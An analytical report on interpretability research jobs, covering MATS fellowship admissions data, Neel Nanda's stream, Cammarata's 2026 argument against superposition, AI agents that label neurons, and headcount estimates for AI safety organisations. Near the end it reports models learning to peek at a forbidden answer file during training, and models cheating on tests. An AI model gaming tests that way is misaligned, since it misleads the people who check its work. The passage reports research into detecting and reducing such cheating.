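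Transluce doesn't depend on OpenAI for income, but it needs OpenAI's permission for access. Without that access, it could still study released models and investigate incidents, so its researchers would lose a project but probably keep their jobs. Losing its donors would be more serious, because it couldn't sell shares to get through a bad year. It could start charging AI companies for assessments, which would save some jobs but make its staff depend on the companies they assess.

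## Fellowships: many applicants for few places

Grants also pay for fellowships, a common way into interpretability for people who haven't published much research. One of the best documented is MATS (now short for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security), an AI safety programme with offices in Berkeley and London. MATS (2026) reported in January that it had supported over 500 researchers since late 2021. The programme's subjects range from cybersecurity to government policy, so its totals reflect interest in AI safety generally, not just interpretability.

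### From application to extension

A MATS fellow spends 10 to 12 weeks on a research project under a mentor, who typically works at an AI company, a nonprofit laboratory or a government institute. A fellowship stream is the set of places that one mentor or team supervises. MATS tells fellows to expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, plus messages in between. Most fellows also meet weekly with a MATS research manager, who helps when a project stalls.

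In summer 2026, admission had three stages. The first was a general application that took an hour or two. Applicants described their background and chose broad subjects such as empirical research, theory or policy. A language model screened out only about a tenth of applicants, those who clearly fell short.

In the second stage, language models scored the remaining applications against written criteria. For empirical research, research skills counted for 50% of the total, technical skills such as programming for 35% and soft skills for 15%. MATS also multiplied the research score by 1 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant, by 0.85 if it was in an adjacent area and by 0.6 if it was distant. An applicant who scored 8 out of 10 for research skills therefore got 4 points towards the total with directly relevant experience and 2.4 with distant experience. That gap of 1.6 points is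 larger than the 1.5 that a perfect score for soft skills would add, so an excellent biologist who wanted to change field was at a large disadvantage.

Applicants chose particular mentors only in the third stage. Each stream reviewed the people who had picked it, often with a work test or interview, and ranked the ones it wanted. MATS then made offers and put the others on a waiting list.

Fellows receive a stipend, housing and office space. In winter 2023–24 the stipend was $4,800 a month, or $30 an hour, down from $40 an hour the previous summer. MATS estimates that the lower rate let it fund about 18 more fellows. It had asked alumni for the lowest stipend they would have accepted. The average was $2,160 a month, and 35% would have come for nothing. But the alumni already knew they had enjoyed the programme, and the survey left out anyone the pay had kept away. For recent programmes, Longterm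 Wiki's *MATS ML Alignment Theory Scholars program*, a machine-written page, lists a stipend of $15,000, which is plausible because $30 an hour for twelve 40-hour weeks is $14,400.

Fellows can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. According to MATS, 75 of the 98 fellows in the summer 2025 programme stayed on. The extension delays when fellows need jobs, so someone who started in June 2026 and took a 12-month extension might not have to find a post until September 2027.

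### Applicants and places

| Programme | Applicants | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 461 | 69 | 15.0% |
| Winter 2023–24 | 429 | 63 | 14.7% |
| Summer 2026 | 2,203 | 126 | 5.7% |

Of the 69 people MATS accepted into its training phase in summer 2023, 60 went on to the research phase, so 13% of applicants reached it. The summer 2026 figures come from MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* and count offers. Between the two summers, the number of applicants nearly quintupled and the number of places nearly doubled, so an applicant's chance of a place fell from about one in seven to about one in 17.

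Part of the increase probably comes from an easier application. In 2023 mentors usually set hard questions or tasks, and MATS accepted that this would deter some promising people. For summer 2026 it shortened the form, so a mildly curious person could apply in an evening. Only the 804 people who reached the third stage chose mentors and took their tests, and 16% of them received an offer, about the same share as among all applicants in 2023. The two groups aren't equivalent, because MATS had already rejected most of the low scorers before the third stage. But the fall from 15% to 6% overstates how much harder it became for serious applicants to get in.

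Some people also apply more than once. In an unsigned analysis of its admissions, dated 10 May, MATS (2026) found that returning applicants did better than first-time applicants, mostly because they passed the early stages more often. Adding up applicants across cohorts would count these people more than once.

MATS's *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* reports that 604 people applied in the third stage to at least one of eight interpretability streams, not including Neel Nanda's. The streams ranked 41 of them, or 6.8%, and put a lot of weight on mathematical skill. Across the whole programme, two thirds of ranked applicants got offers. If the same was true here, about 27 of the 41 did, though some offers may have come from streams in other subjects.

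The 604 interpretability applicants were three quarters of the 804 people who reached the third stage, but applicants could choose as many streams as they liked. In the same round, 699 people applied to streams that test models for dangerous capabilities and 627 to streams on control and oversight. The three counts add up to 1,930, so applicants chose more than two of the three subjects on average. Many may have wanted any place in AI safety without preferring interpretability.

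Interpretability was still the most crowded of the three areas, with about 76 applicants per stream, compared with 64 for dangerous capabilities and 48 for control and oversight. Its streams also ranked the smallest share of their applicants.

### Neel Nanda's stream

Nanda chooses his fellows through a separate process, which opens a few weeks earlier and includes a trial. For winter 2023–24 he asked applicants to spend about 10 hours, and at most 16, working on a small open problem in mechanistic interpretability and show him the result. He took 30 people into the trial, and 10 of them continued to the main programme.

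*Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Ha, 2025) describes a process planned for about 32 people to enter a five-week online trial in February and about eight to continue to 12 weeks of in-person research from June. Someone in the trial therefore had roughly a one-in-four chance of continuing. An applicant's chance was much lower and depended on how many others applied. With 400 applicants, a number chosen only for illustration, 8% would have entered the trial and 2% would have reached the research phase.

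The trial resembles the job more closely than an ordinary application does. In winter 2023–24, trainees spent three weeks watching Nanda do research, reading papers such as Elhage and colleagues' on toy models, and programming in pairs. They then had two weeks to do a research project with a partner, and Nanda based his decisions mainly on the results. Fourteen more people sat in as auditors, knowing they could not continue.

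The trial also changes as the field does. In 2023 its lectures covered sparse autoencoders as well as the core techniques. By 2026 Nanda was offering fellows projects in pragmatic interpretability.

Nanda could not easily take many more people. He meets each pair of fellows for an hour and a half a week, so eight fellows take up six hours, not counting the time he spends reading drafts and answering messages. Other mentors have the same problem. In winter 2023–24, 95% of them told MATS that another fellow would have slowed progress on their own projects.

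Some of Nanda's trainees also went through the general admissions process, which allows a small comparison of the two methods. MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?* covers 23 of them in summer 2026. Nine had passed on the central score and 14 had been rejected. Streams ranked five of the nine (56%) and eight of the 14 (57%), so among people Nanda had already picked, the score made no difference to who was ranked. However, the count may include Nanda's own rankings, in which case it partly reflects his own earlier choices. MATS concluded that the 14 were below its bar, but left open whether Nanda had seen something that the score doesn't measure.

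### How well applications predict performance

The unsigned analysis by MATS also compared earlier cohorts' applications with the ratings that mentors later gave the fellows. The applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in three successive cohorts. The summary gives a maximum of about 25%, although the middle cohort's figure was 34%.

Even explaining 25% of the variance in mentors' ratings is not much help in judging one person. If ratings typically differ from the average by one point, a prediction based on the application would still typically miss by 0.87 points, the square root of the remaining 75%. A programme that uses such predictions will turn away many people who would have done well and admit some who disappoint their mentors.

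The most surprising result is that good scores on a general programming test from the company CodeSignal predicted admission but, in three cohorts, had almost no correlation with the mentors' later ratings. The analysis recommends giving the test less weight or dropping it.

That doesn't prove the test is useless. Mentors rate only the people who got in, and in winter 2023–24, 40% of those had a perfect score, compared with 15% of all applicants. The test cannot distinguish between fellows with perfect scores, and those with low scores presumably got in because of some other strength. It might still identify applicants who can't program well enough to do the work.

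The mentors' ratings are also a rough measure. Mentors who rated a fellow highly on one quality tended to rate them highly on the others, and a single overall impression accounted for 60–70% of the variation. Average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 across four cohorts, even though MATS began to centralise its admissions in the last of them. The changes may have had little effect, or mentors may give most fellows about 7 regardless of their qualities.

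The analysis relies on private application data, so outsiders can't repeat the calculations. Its figure of 126 offers is consistent with the 120 fellows MATS announced. MATS reported in 2024 that some applicants with perfect programming scores did not get in, which agrees with the finding that the test was an imperfect guide. In May it was still unknown whether the 2026 process had chosen better researchers, because the programme had not begun. For now, a rejection from MATS is weak evidence against a job applicant.

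### Other ways in

Goodfire announced an interpretability fellowship in October 2025, and Anthropic runs a fellows programme that covers safety research more widely. Constellation, an office for AI safety researchers in Berkeley, ran the Astra Fellowship in the same winter as MATS's 2023–24 programme and adopted the same stipend. Some mentors told MATS that they would otherwise have mentored for another programme, so a new fellowship may take mentors from an existing one instead of adding places.

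Other programmes suit people at an earlier stage. ARENA teaches the practical machine learning that empirical research requires, and SPAR matches part-time researchers with mentors. One MATS alumnus from 2023 learned more machine learning at ARENA afterwards and would have preferred to attend MATS a year later. Someone seeking one job by this route might apply to SPAR, ARENA, MATS, Goodfire and Anthropic within two years, and would be counted as an applicant at each.

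### What happens to fellows afterwards

In 2024 MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes, the last of which was in summer 2023. Of the 72 who replied, 49% were working or interning on alignment or control, and 29% were doing alignment research independently. One person (1.4%) was working on making AI more capable.

The 72 respondents were 46% of the alumni, which implies a total of about 157. Of the respondents, 35 (49%) were working or interning in the field. The share among all alumni could be anywhere from 22%, if none of the 85 who didn't reply were doing so, to 76%, if all of them were. People who have done well are more likely to answer such surveys, and the unsigned analysis treats the results of a later MATS survey, also voluntary, as an upper limit for this reason. The true share in 2024 was therefore probably below 49%.

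Not all of the 35 had permanent jobs, since the category includes interns. Independent researchers often live on grants that last a few months. One respondent had been applying for AI safety posts for years and now found short-term grants too stressful.

Of the survey's 72 respondents, 54% had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews. In this group, 64% of those who gave details had accepted an offer. If the others in this group did equally well, about 25 respondents, or roughly a third, found a job this way.

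Later figures sound better. In its autumn 2025 call for applications, MATS said that 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. This is close to the 2024 survey's 78%, which includes independent researchers, so the later figure may include them too. MATS also counted more than 200 alumni at organisations such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, METR and the UK's AI Security Institute. This count is stronger evidence of demand, because those organisations chose to take the alumni on. It may also be less biased, since MATS said in 2024 that it was looking up where each alumnus worked, mostly from public information. But it covers every subject MATS supports, not only interpretability.

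By Nanda's count, seven of the roughly 50 people he had mentored were doing interpretability research at leading AI companies in the summer of 2025. Others went to universities or government, or to different kinds of safety work. Joseph Bloom, a fellow whom Nanda mentored in winter 2023–24, now leads the UK AI Security Institute's work on model transparency, according to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*. Bloom also maintained TransformerLens and wrote SAE Lens, two software packages that interpretability researchers use, so it is hard to know how much the fellowship contributed to Bloom's career.

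### Whether so many applicants mean there are jobs

A fellowship's rejection rate does not show how many of its fellows later get research jobs. Two programmes that each receive 2,000 applications for 100 places could both advertise that they reject 95% of applicants, even if all the fellows from one had research jobs within a year and only ten from the other did.

The number of places is also a poor guide to demand for researchers, because it depends on donors' money, mentors' time and MATS's views about which research matters. In winter 2023–24, 44% of fellows' research was on interpretability. MATS thought mechanistic interpretability was over-represented and planned to reduce interpretability's share to 35% the following summer, although interpretability still attracted the most mentors and applicants. The planned reduction would have suggested that demand was falling, but in June 2024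 Anthropic was trying to expand its interpretability team by almost 40%.

A better argument that fellowships reflect demand is that companies and laboratories let their researchers spend hours each week on fellows, and probably expect something in return, such as a chance to try out future colleagues. MATS says that people in its largest joint stream often go on to Anthropic, Redwood Research or OpenAI, all of which have supplied mentors. Some mentors have hired their fellows straight after the programme, but such hiring can change quickly. The number of fellows who named funding as an obstacle to their careers rose between the start and end of the winter 2023–24 programme, after falling during the previous summer's programme, and MATS suggested that fewer mentors had hired their fellows immediately.

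Employers can also struggle to fill jobs while many applicants struggle to find one. In summer 2023, one mentor judged none of the applicants good enough and took no fellows. The following winter, mentors judged that 23 of the 56 fellows they assessed could get an offer from an AI company's safety team within a year if they wanted one. They did not think such an offer likely for the other 33, each of whom had been chosen over about six other applicants.

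Pay also suggests that employers were competing hard for experienced people while fellowships had plenty of applicants. A fellowship stipend of $4,800 a month is $57,600 a year, and many alumni would have accepted less. At about the same time, Anthropic was advertising at least $320,000 for an interpretability manager. Fellowships could cut their stipends by a quarter and still reject 85% of applicants.

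Applicants also want to work in the same few places. When 23 fellows in the winter 2023–24 programme named the organisations they would most like to see at a careers fair, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI came top. Nanda, who works for one of them, thought this was reasonable for people in interpretability, saying the main other options at the time were Apollo Research and university groups.

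If fellows were spread across topics in the same proportions as the research, about 28 of that winter's 63 fellows worked on interpretability. The main programme ended in March 2024. Three months later, Anthropic's interpretability team was looking for senior engineers and managers, while almost half of the winter's fellows were still students.

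## 2026: clearer neurons and AI agents that do interpretability work

The work that fellowships prepare people for changed again in 2026. Researchers found evidence that they could read many of a language model's neurons without first training a sparse autoencoder. They also began using AI agents, which are language models that plan a task and carry it out with software tools, for much of this work. Both developments make interpretability cheaper, but it isn't clear whether employers will hire more researchers or fewer as a result.

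### Cammarata's case against superposition

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition and that most neurons have one main job. He had helped produce that evidence. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, where a feature for cars seemed to spread into unrelated neurons for dogs. They thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to retrieve. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons, and he knows of no other published circuit like it.

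His new reading of the cat-and-car neuron as a V-shape detector also fits its other responses. According to Hindustan Times, the neuron fires for foxes' faces and pool tables but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a page on a news aggregator, reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

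Cammarata's strongest evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. When he and his colleagues first studied the network, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. He retrained it at the same size and on the same data, adding design improvements that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn, and now finds 99–100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks overlap unrelated features when they run out of neurons, the small versions should have been the hardest to read. He found them readable too, but with coarser neurons, such as one for all cars where a larger network had several for different kinds of car. This is good evidence about one image network, but it does not show that language models behave the same way.

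Cammarata's alternative to superposition is what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron adds new meanings during training that branch off from its old ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic. In another case, which thezvi quotes, a neuron responded to "pr", some Bengali text and encoded web addresses. Cammarata decoded the addresses and found words beginning with "pr".

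If a network packs unrelated features together arbitrarily, a researcher learns little from seeing which ones share a neuron and has to train a second model to separate them, but if the features are related, the researcher can start with the neuron itself. Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis. His employer, Goodfire, sells tools for reading models, so it has an interest in the hypothesis being true.

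### What the percentages measure

Much of the excitement was about how many neurons Cammarata could now interpret.

| When | Model | What he counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-2 XL | Neurons that passed an automated test of interpretability, at its most generous | 1.7% |
| 2026 | GPT-2 XL | Neurons with one main meaning, in a random sample of 500 | About 70% |
| 2026 | Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles with one main job, in a preliminary audit | About 90% |

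A *neuron pole* is one sign, positive or negative, of a neuron's activation. A neuron with a ReLU has only one pole, because its activation never falls below zero. In newer models such as Qwen3-32B, each neuron multiplies two numbers to get its activation. One, the gate, is positive or close to zero, while the other can have either sign. With a gate of 3, the activation is 6 if the other number is 2, and −6 if it is −2. The neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed list of numbers and adds the result to a running total that the model passes from layer to layer. An activation of −6 therefore pushes the total in the opposite direction from an activation of 6, and the two can serve different purposes.

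As thezvi points out, the rise from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison. The figures come from different models and tests, and one counts neurons while the other counts poles. If 10% of poles lack a single main job, up to 20% of neurons could have at least one such pole. Even a neuron whose poles each have one job may have two unrelated jobs. The two figures for GPT-2 XL are easier to compare fairly, but the test still changed. OpenAI's 2023 project scored each machine-written explanation by how well another model could use it to guess the neuron's activations, so a neuron with a clear meaning would have failed if its explanation was poor.

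With 500 randomly chosen neurons, the 70% figure has a margin of error of about four percentage points at 95% confidence. The judgement of what counts as one meaning could change the figure much more. Cammarata says the share depends on how far down a neuron's weaker activations the researcher looks. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. When he considered only strong activations in the neurons he had examined more closely, about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures, but these samples were small. He warns against treating any single score as precise, and says he included one because early readers wanted at least a rough number.

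Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks the definition is too loose. In IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, he calls the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", and says several of the examples still look polysemantic to him. An example from Hyperdimensional, a newsletter sympathetic to Cammarata, shows the problem. It describes an imaginary neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit and ceramic tiles, and suggests that the common factor might be that they all come from Italy. Because a clever person can find something in common between almost any four objects, such a description is useful only if it also predicts how the neuron will respond to new ones.

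Nanda's worry about guaranteeing a complete picture would remain even if every neuron had a good description, because neurons act together. The example given in Hindustan Times is a neuron for pointed objects that forms part of a plan to take over the world only when it fires together with a representation of socks. GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons make about 47 billion possible pairs, and a plan could involve many more than two neurons, so nobody can check every combination one by one.

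In the passages that thezvi quotes, Cammarata answers that understanding accumulates, as in a crossword. Each neuron that researchers understand limits what its neighbours could be doing, so he thinks understanding a whole network may be easier than searching for the parts that matter most. He doubts that researchers looking for "deception" would find it in one place, since it probably depends on many smaller parts. He says the hope that this approach might be most of what the field needs is highly speculative.

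### What other researchers have found since

The studies published in the following weeks tested parts of the argument rather than repeating the audit of Qwen3-32B. On 10 November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reported experiments on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a few of its many blocks of neurons for each token, whereas a dense model uses all its neurons. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those blocks to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. The researchers also grouped each neuron's activity by the purpose it served in the rest of the network. Most neurons had one purpose, or one that mattered far more than the others.

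This supports Cammarata, but it isn't an independent check, since he is one of the paper's five authors and it comes from the same company. The paper is also more cautious than his essay and acknowledges that some neurons really are polysemantic. It describes "important" firings but leaves the weak ones largely unexplained. Ryan Greenblatt argued in 2023 that a small loss of performance can represent a large share of what a model has learned, and the same doubt applies to the 2.9%.

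The best outside test so far covers only how many neurons a model uses. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 28 November 2026) measured the share of neurons that 23 open models had to keep for each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, still far more than the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues kept. But their 7.8% excludes one block of neurons that is always on, and dense models have no equivalent of choosing a few blocks first.

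But the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest. A sparse set of neurons can therefore still be large, and explaining one word of output means reading more neurons in a large model than in a small one. The experiment did not test whether the neurons had clear meanings, so the post's title goes beyond the results.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, examines what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for two seemingly unrelated inputs, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John".

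Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that 99% of neurons have one meaning, because a neuron could contribute one concept in one sentence and an unrelated one in the next. They also found that many neurons contribute to recalling a single fact, though these neurons generally represent related concepts.

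Arora and colleagues, working outside Goodfire, had already used ordinary neurons to trace how a language model carries out a task, something researchers had used sparse autoencoders to do. Together, the studies make it more likely that neurons are a reasonable place to start. They don't establish that superposition is rare in every model, or that a list of neuron descriptions would reveal a dangerous plan.

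### What the agents do

Studying each neuron in GPT-2 XL for ten minutes would take one person over 51,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. GPT-2 XL dates from 2019 and is tiny by current standards. For this reason, Cammarata's approach depends on agents, and he recommends running experiments at a scale no human team could manage.

Tigges and colleagues had agents experiment on neurons and write a short description of each. The researchers then tested whether another language model, acting as a judge, could use the descriptions in place of the neuron:

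- Given a passage of text, the judge had to predict whether the neuron would fire. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- For the neuron's strong activations, a simulation had to predict its behaviour token by token. The team switched the neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse, and put the simulated values in its place. This undid 73% of the damage that a simulation could possibly have undone.
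- A model also had to write new text that would activate the neuron. Some of the results made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Of the three tests, writing the text is the hardest to pass with a vague description, because a description that fitted the old examples by luck would probably not lead to examples that activate the neuron more strongly. The 95% figure is less impressive than it looks. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage out of every thousand and the judge is wrong 5% of the time. In a thousand passages, the judge would flag about 50 in which the neuron was silent, along with the one in which it fired. Random text is also an easy comparison. A description that mentions only mountains might separate a neuron for Colorado from random text, but it would wrongly predict that the neuron fires on a passage about Switzerland's mountains.

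Agents also choose which neurons to use. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to pick neurons that might detect harmful text. These neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Google DeepMind's team found the same pattern with sparse autoencoders in 2025. However, neither neurons nor autoencoders need labelled examples.

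In these studies, agents did well at tasks where a program can score thousands of answers. They are less reliable when the measurement itself is at fault. An automated description of the "John" neuron failed to mention John because it covered only what made the neuron fire. The tool that Cammarata used showed the Titanic neuron as having unrelated jobs, when it was often detecting that the next word would be "boat", because the tool examined only the preceding words. In both cases, running the same tool on more neurons would have repeated the mistake, and somebody had to notice that the tool was examining the wrong thing. Greenblatt's experience with agents in the Hugging Face investigation was similar.

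Clearer neurons and AI agents together have probably made some projects smaller. Five people wrote the Goodfire paper, while Anthropic's 2024 paper about sparse autoencoders in Claude 3 Sonnet had 26 authors. The comparison is rough because Anthropic first had to train its autoencoders, a step Goodfire could skip. But Cammarata recommends skipping that step, and the engineers who built the pipelines for it were the people Anthropic most wanted to hire in 2024.

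### Fewer posts or more

The number of researchers a company needs depends on how many questions it wants answered and how long each one takes. Suppose a company has ten interpretability researchers who each finish two investigations a year. If agents cut the researcher's part of an investigation from six months to two, the same team could finish 60 a year. The company would need only three or four people if it still wanted 20 investigations a year, and would need all ten only if it wanted 60.

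The case for fewer posts is strongest for routine analysis. Agents now label neurons, fit probes and check descriptions against new text, which are also typical first projects for a fellow or a new hire. A company might keep its experienced researchers, who can tell when a tool's results are misleading, and hire fewer beginners. It might also move part of its salary budget to computing, because running agents on millions of neurons costs money.

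The work may also grow without creating jobs. If larger models use twenty times as many neurons per token, there is twenty times as much to describe, but people would do very little of that work. Cammarata's plan to map whole networks would need an enormous number of experiments but perhaps only a small team to supervise them.

The number of posts could grow, because companies may want many more investigations once the results are useful. Goodfire gave an example on 5 November, when it announced a way of using signals from inside a model during training. Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that researchers gave models maths puzzles and told them not to open a file containing the answers. Ordinary training rewarded correct answers however the models reached them, and the models learned to look in the file almost every time. Goodfire's method uses a probe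 to reward the model for solving the task in the right way, which the company says sharply reduces cheating.

AI companies would have reason to pay for such a method, because their models have cheated on tests in ways that caused real harm. So far Goodfire has tested it only on models about 1/300th the size of the most advanced ones. It also works only on concepts that researchers have already identified inside the model, so someone has to find them first and then check that the cheating has really stopped. This work would have to be repeated for each new model, although agents could do a growing share of it.

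Better tools can also uncover problems that nobody was paying to solve. Shone and Dunlap tested methods of "unlearning", or training a model to forget dangerous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. They concluded that most of the methods seem to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A developer that had relied on one of those methods would now need someone to find out whether users could bring the knowledge back. The study also found that neurons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours in models, which could matter to the outside assessors now working at OpenAI.

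Employers' statements and actions give some support to the case for more jobs. In February, Goodfire planned to grow rapidly although it also sells the Silico agent, so it evidently did not expect automation to remove its own need for staff. But the announcement came months before the neuron papers, and a customer that buys Silico may decide not to hire a researcher of its own. Sam Altman's interest in Cammarata's work, which The Information reported, suggests that a promising result can attract an employer's attention and money. But Cammarata is only one researcher and was already well known, so this is weak evidence of how many others OpenAI would hire.

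Evžen Wybitul, whom thezvi quotes, joked that people at OpenAI who don't work on interpretability were treating the essay as the second coming, while interpretability researchers, including Leo Gao, were calling it fine. This split matters for hiring because executives decide how much money a team gets and may be more easily impressed than specialists. That could create new posts quickly, but those posts would be vulnerable if the method did less than the executives expected.

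Sparse autoencoder specialists have the most to lose if Cammarata is right, because his method doesn't need a dictionary. They could still apply their experience of saving activations, finding what a unit responds to and testing this by switching the unit off to neurons, but they would no longer need to know how to revive dead features.

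## How many posts there are and who provides them

Nobody regularly counts interpretability posts, so it will be hard to tell whether AI agents are creating jobs or replacing them. The best starting point is Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a census of AI safety organisations from September 2025. It suggests that the field is small and that two employers provide more than half of the posts, though several of its figures are shaky.

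### The September 2025 census

McAleese listed the safety organisations he could find, partly from data that MATS shared, and estimated each one's staff in full-time equivalents. He looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, and made what he calls an intuitive guess. For the big AI companies, he also used their research agendas and tried to count only teams that work on safety full-time.

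He estimated that 67 active organisations had 604 FTEs doing technical research, about twice his 2022 estimate of 300. About 500 more worked on non-technical subjects such as policy. An earlier version gave 620 technical FTEs and listed Apart Research twice.

McAleese puts each organisation in a single category. He puts ten of the active ones under interpretability, and his estimates for them add up to 122 FTEs, a fifth of the technical total.

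| Organisation | Estimated FTEs | Share of the 122 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 | 33% |
| Goodfire | 29 | 24% |
| Transluce | 15 | 12% |
| David Bau's university group | 12 | 10% |
| Timaeus | 8 | 7% |
| Tilde | 5 | 4% |
| Max Tegmark's university group | 5 | 4% |
| Guide Labs | 4 | 3% |
| Simplex | 2 | 2% |
| Decode Research | 2 | 2% |

Anthropic and Goodfire together have 69 of the 122 posts, or 57%. Economists measure concentration by squaring each employer's share and adding the results. Here the sum is about 0.2, the same as for a market with five employers of equal size. Someone with a narrow specialism therefore has much less choice than a list of ten employers suggests.

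Funding for the posts is also concentrated. One AI company pays for a third of them, and one start-up's investors pay for most of another quarter. Transluce and Timaeus, which depend largely on grants and donations, account for 19%, and the two university groups for 14%.

### What the figure of 122 gets wrong

The biggest problem with McAleese's count is that it puts each organisation in a single category. Google DeepMind's 30 FTEs are under miscellaneous safety research, OpenAI's 15 under language model safety and the UK AI Security Institute's 50 under evaluations. All three employ people who study the insides of models, but none of those people are included in the interpretability total of 122. Adding the eight people who wrote the Google DeepMind interpretability team's March 2025 announcement would bring the total to 130, but there is no equally good figure for OpenAI or the UK AI Security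 Institute.

The census puts all 40 of its estimated FTEs at Anthropic under interpretability. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists 13 safety teams at the company, only one of them called Interpretability. If the 40 are meant to cover all 13 teams, fewer than 40 work on interpretability. But the interpretability team already had 18 people in June 2024 and wanted at least seven more, so it could plausibly have reached 40 by itself by late 2025. In that case the estimate is about right for interpretability but leaves out most of Anthropic's other safety researchers. One reader of the census was surprised at how low the figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were.

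University researchers are probably the largest gap in McAleese's census. Someone at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, told him that it had about 18 technical FTEs, not the 10 he had listed. People who do similar research without calling it AI safety are even easier to miss. For example, Martin Wattenberg's group at Harvard has worked on interpretability for years and isn't in the census.

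Another reader noted that McAleese's new figures for past years were well above his old ones, which suggested that he keeps finding people who were already working in the field. If that continues, the reader argued, the true 2025 total is 50–100% higher than his count. McAleese replied that part of the revision came from a change of method, so this estimate is probably too high. The same undercount in interpretability would mean 183 to 244 FTEs instead of 122. If all the missing people worked for other employers, Anthropic and Goodfire's joint share would fall from 57% to between 28% and 38%.

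Arb Research's estimates of the number of people in each line of safety research provide a rough cross-check. Its reviewers spent about two hours on each line. They estimated 100 to 200 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in reverse engineering, 50 to 100 in sparse autoencoders and related methods, and 30 to 60 in pragmatic interpretability. Their estimates for the 14 lines of work listed under interpretability total 384 to 934 FTEs.

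That sum is too high to use as a headcount, because the reviewers name the same people under several headings. Neel Nanda appears under five. The entries for pragmatic interpretability and "other interpretability" list the same ten names, including Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. It is safest to treat the lower figure for reverse engineering, 100, as a minimum for the whole field. A true total of around 200 in late 2025 would fit both sources, but neither is precise enough to confirm it.

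The census is least useful for measuring growth because McAleese assumed that each organisation had always had its present staff. His method therefore gives Anthropic 40 people in 2021, the year it was founded. For the ten organisations above, it gives 57 FTEs in 2022, 65 in 2023 and 122 in 2024. The 2024 increase comes entirely from the six organisations founded that year, while Anthropic shows no change even though it was hiring heavily. McAleese accepts that his assumption makes the early figures too high.

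No comparable census for 2026 seems to exist. His model projects that technical safety staff will grow by 21% a year. At that rate, 122 would become about 148 by September 2026, but the rate depends on the same assumption. The most likely change is at Goodfire, which planned to grow rapidly after its February funding round.

### Papers have grown much faster than posts

Counts of research papers are more up to date. In 2026 a group with a small grant used a language model to classify every paper accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine learning conferences. Based on titles and abstracts, the model classed 2,328 of the 55,794 papers as AI safety and 657 of those as interpretability, the largest safety subject. Until 2022 the largest had been adversarial robustness, which is about making models resist inputs designed to fool them.

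| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

Between 2022 and 2025, the number of safety papers grew more than fifteenfold, while McAleese's estimates of technical staff only doubled. Unless safety researchers became far more productive, most of the new papers came from people he didn't count.

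The group's second analysis supports the latter. It searched the papers' affiliations and acknowledgements for safety organisations, training programmes and funders. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had such a link. In 2026, 150 (16%) of the 954 papers whose full text the group could retrieve had one. The group thinks it missed about a tenth of the links, and counting those would raise the share to about 17%. Safety organisations are publishing more each year, but researchers elsewhere are increasing their output much faster.

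This is good news for interpretability as a subject but isn't much help to a job seeker. Many of these outside authors are presumably doctoral students, whose posts exist whether they study interpretability or something else. Even among the papers with a link, MATS is behind the most, with 48, and its fellows don't have permanent posts.

Counts of conference papers also miss some of the best-paid work. Anthropic published its papers on toy models and sparse autoencoders on its own website, and Google DeepMind published its negative results as a series of short reports. Anthropic, the largest interpretability employer in the census, has authors on only 51 of the conference safety papers over eight years, compared with 74 for OpenAI and 107 for Google DeepMind.

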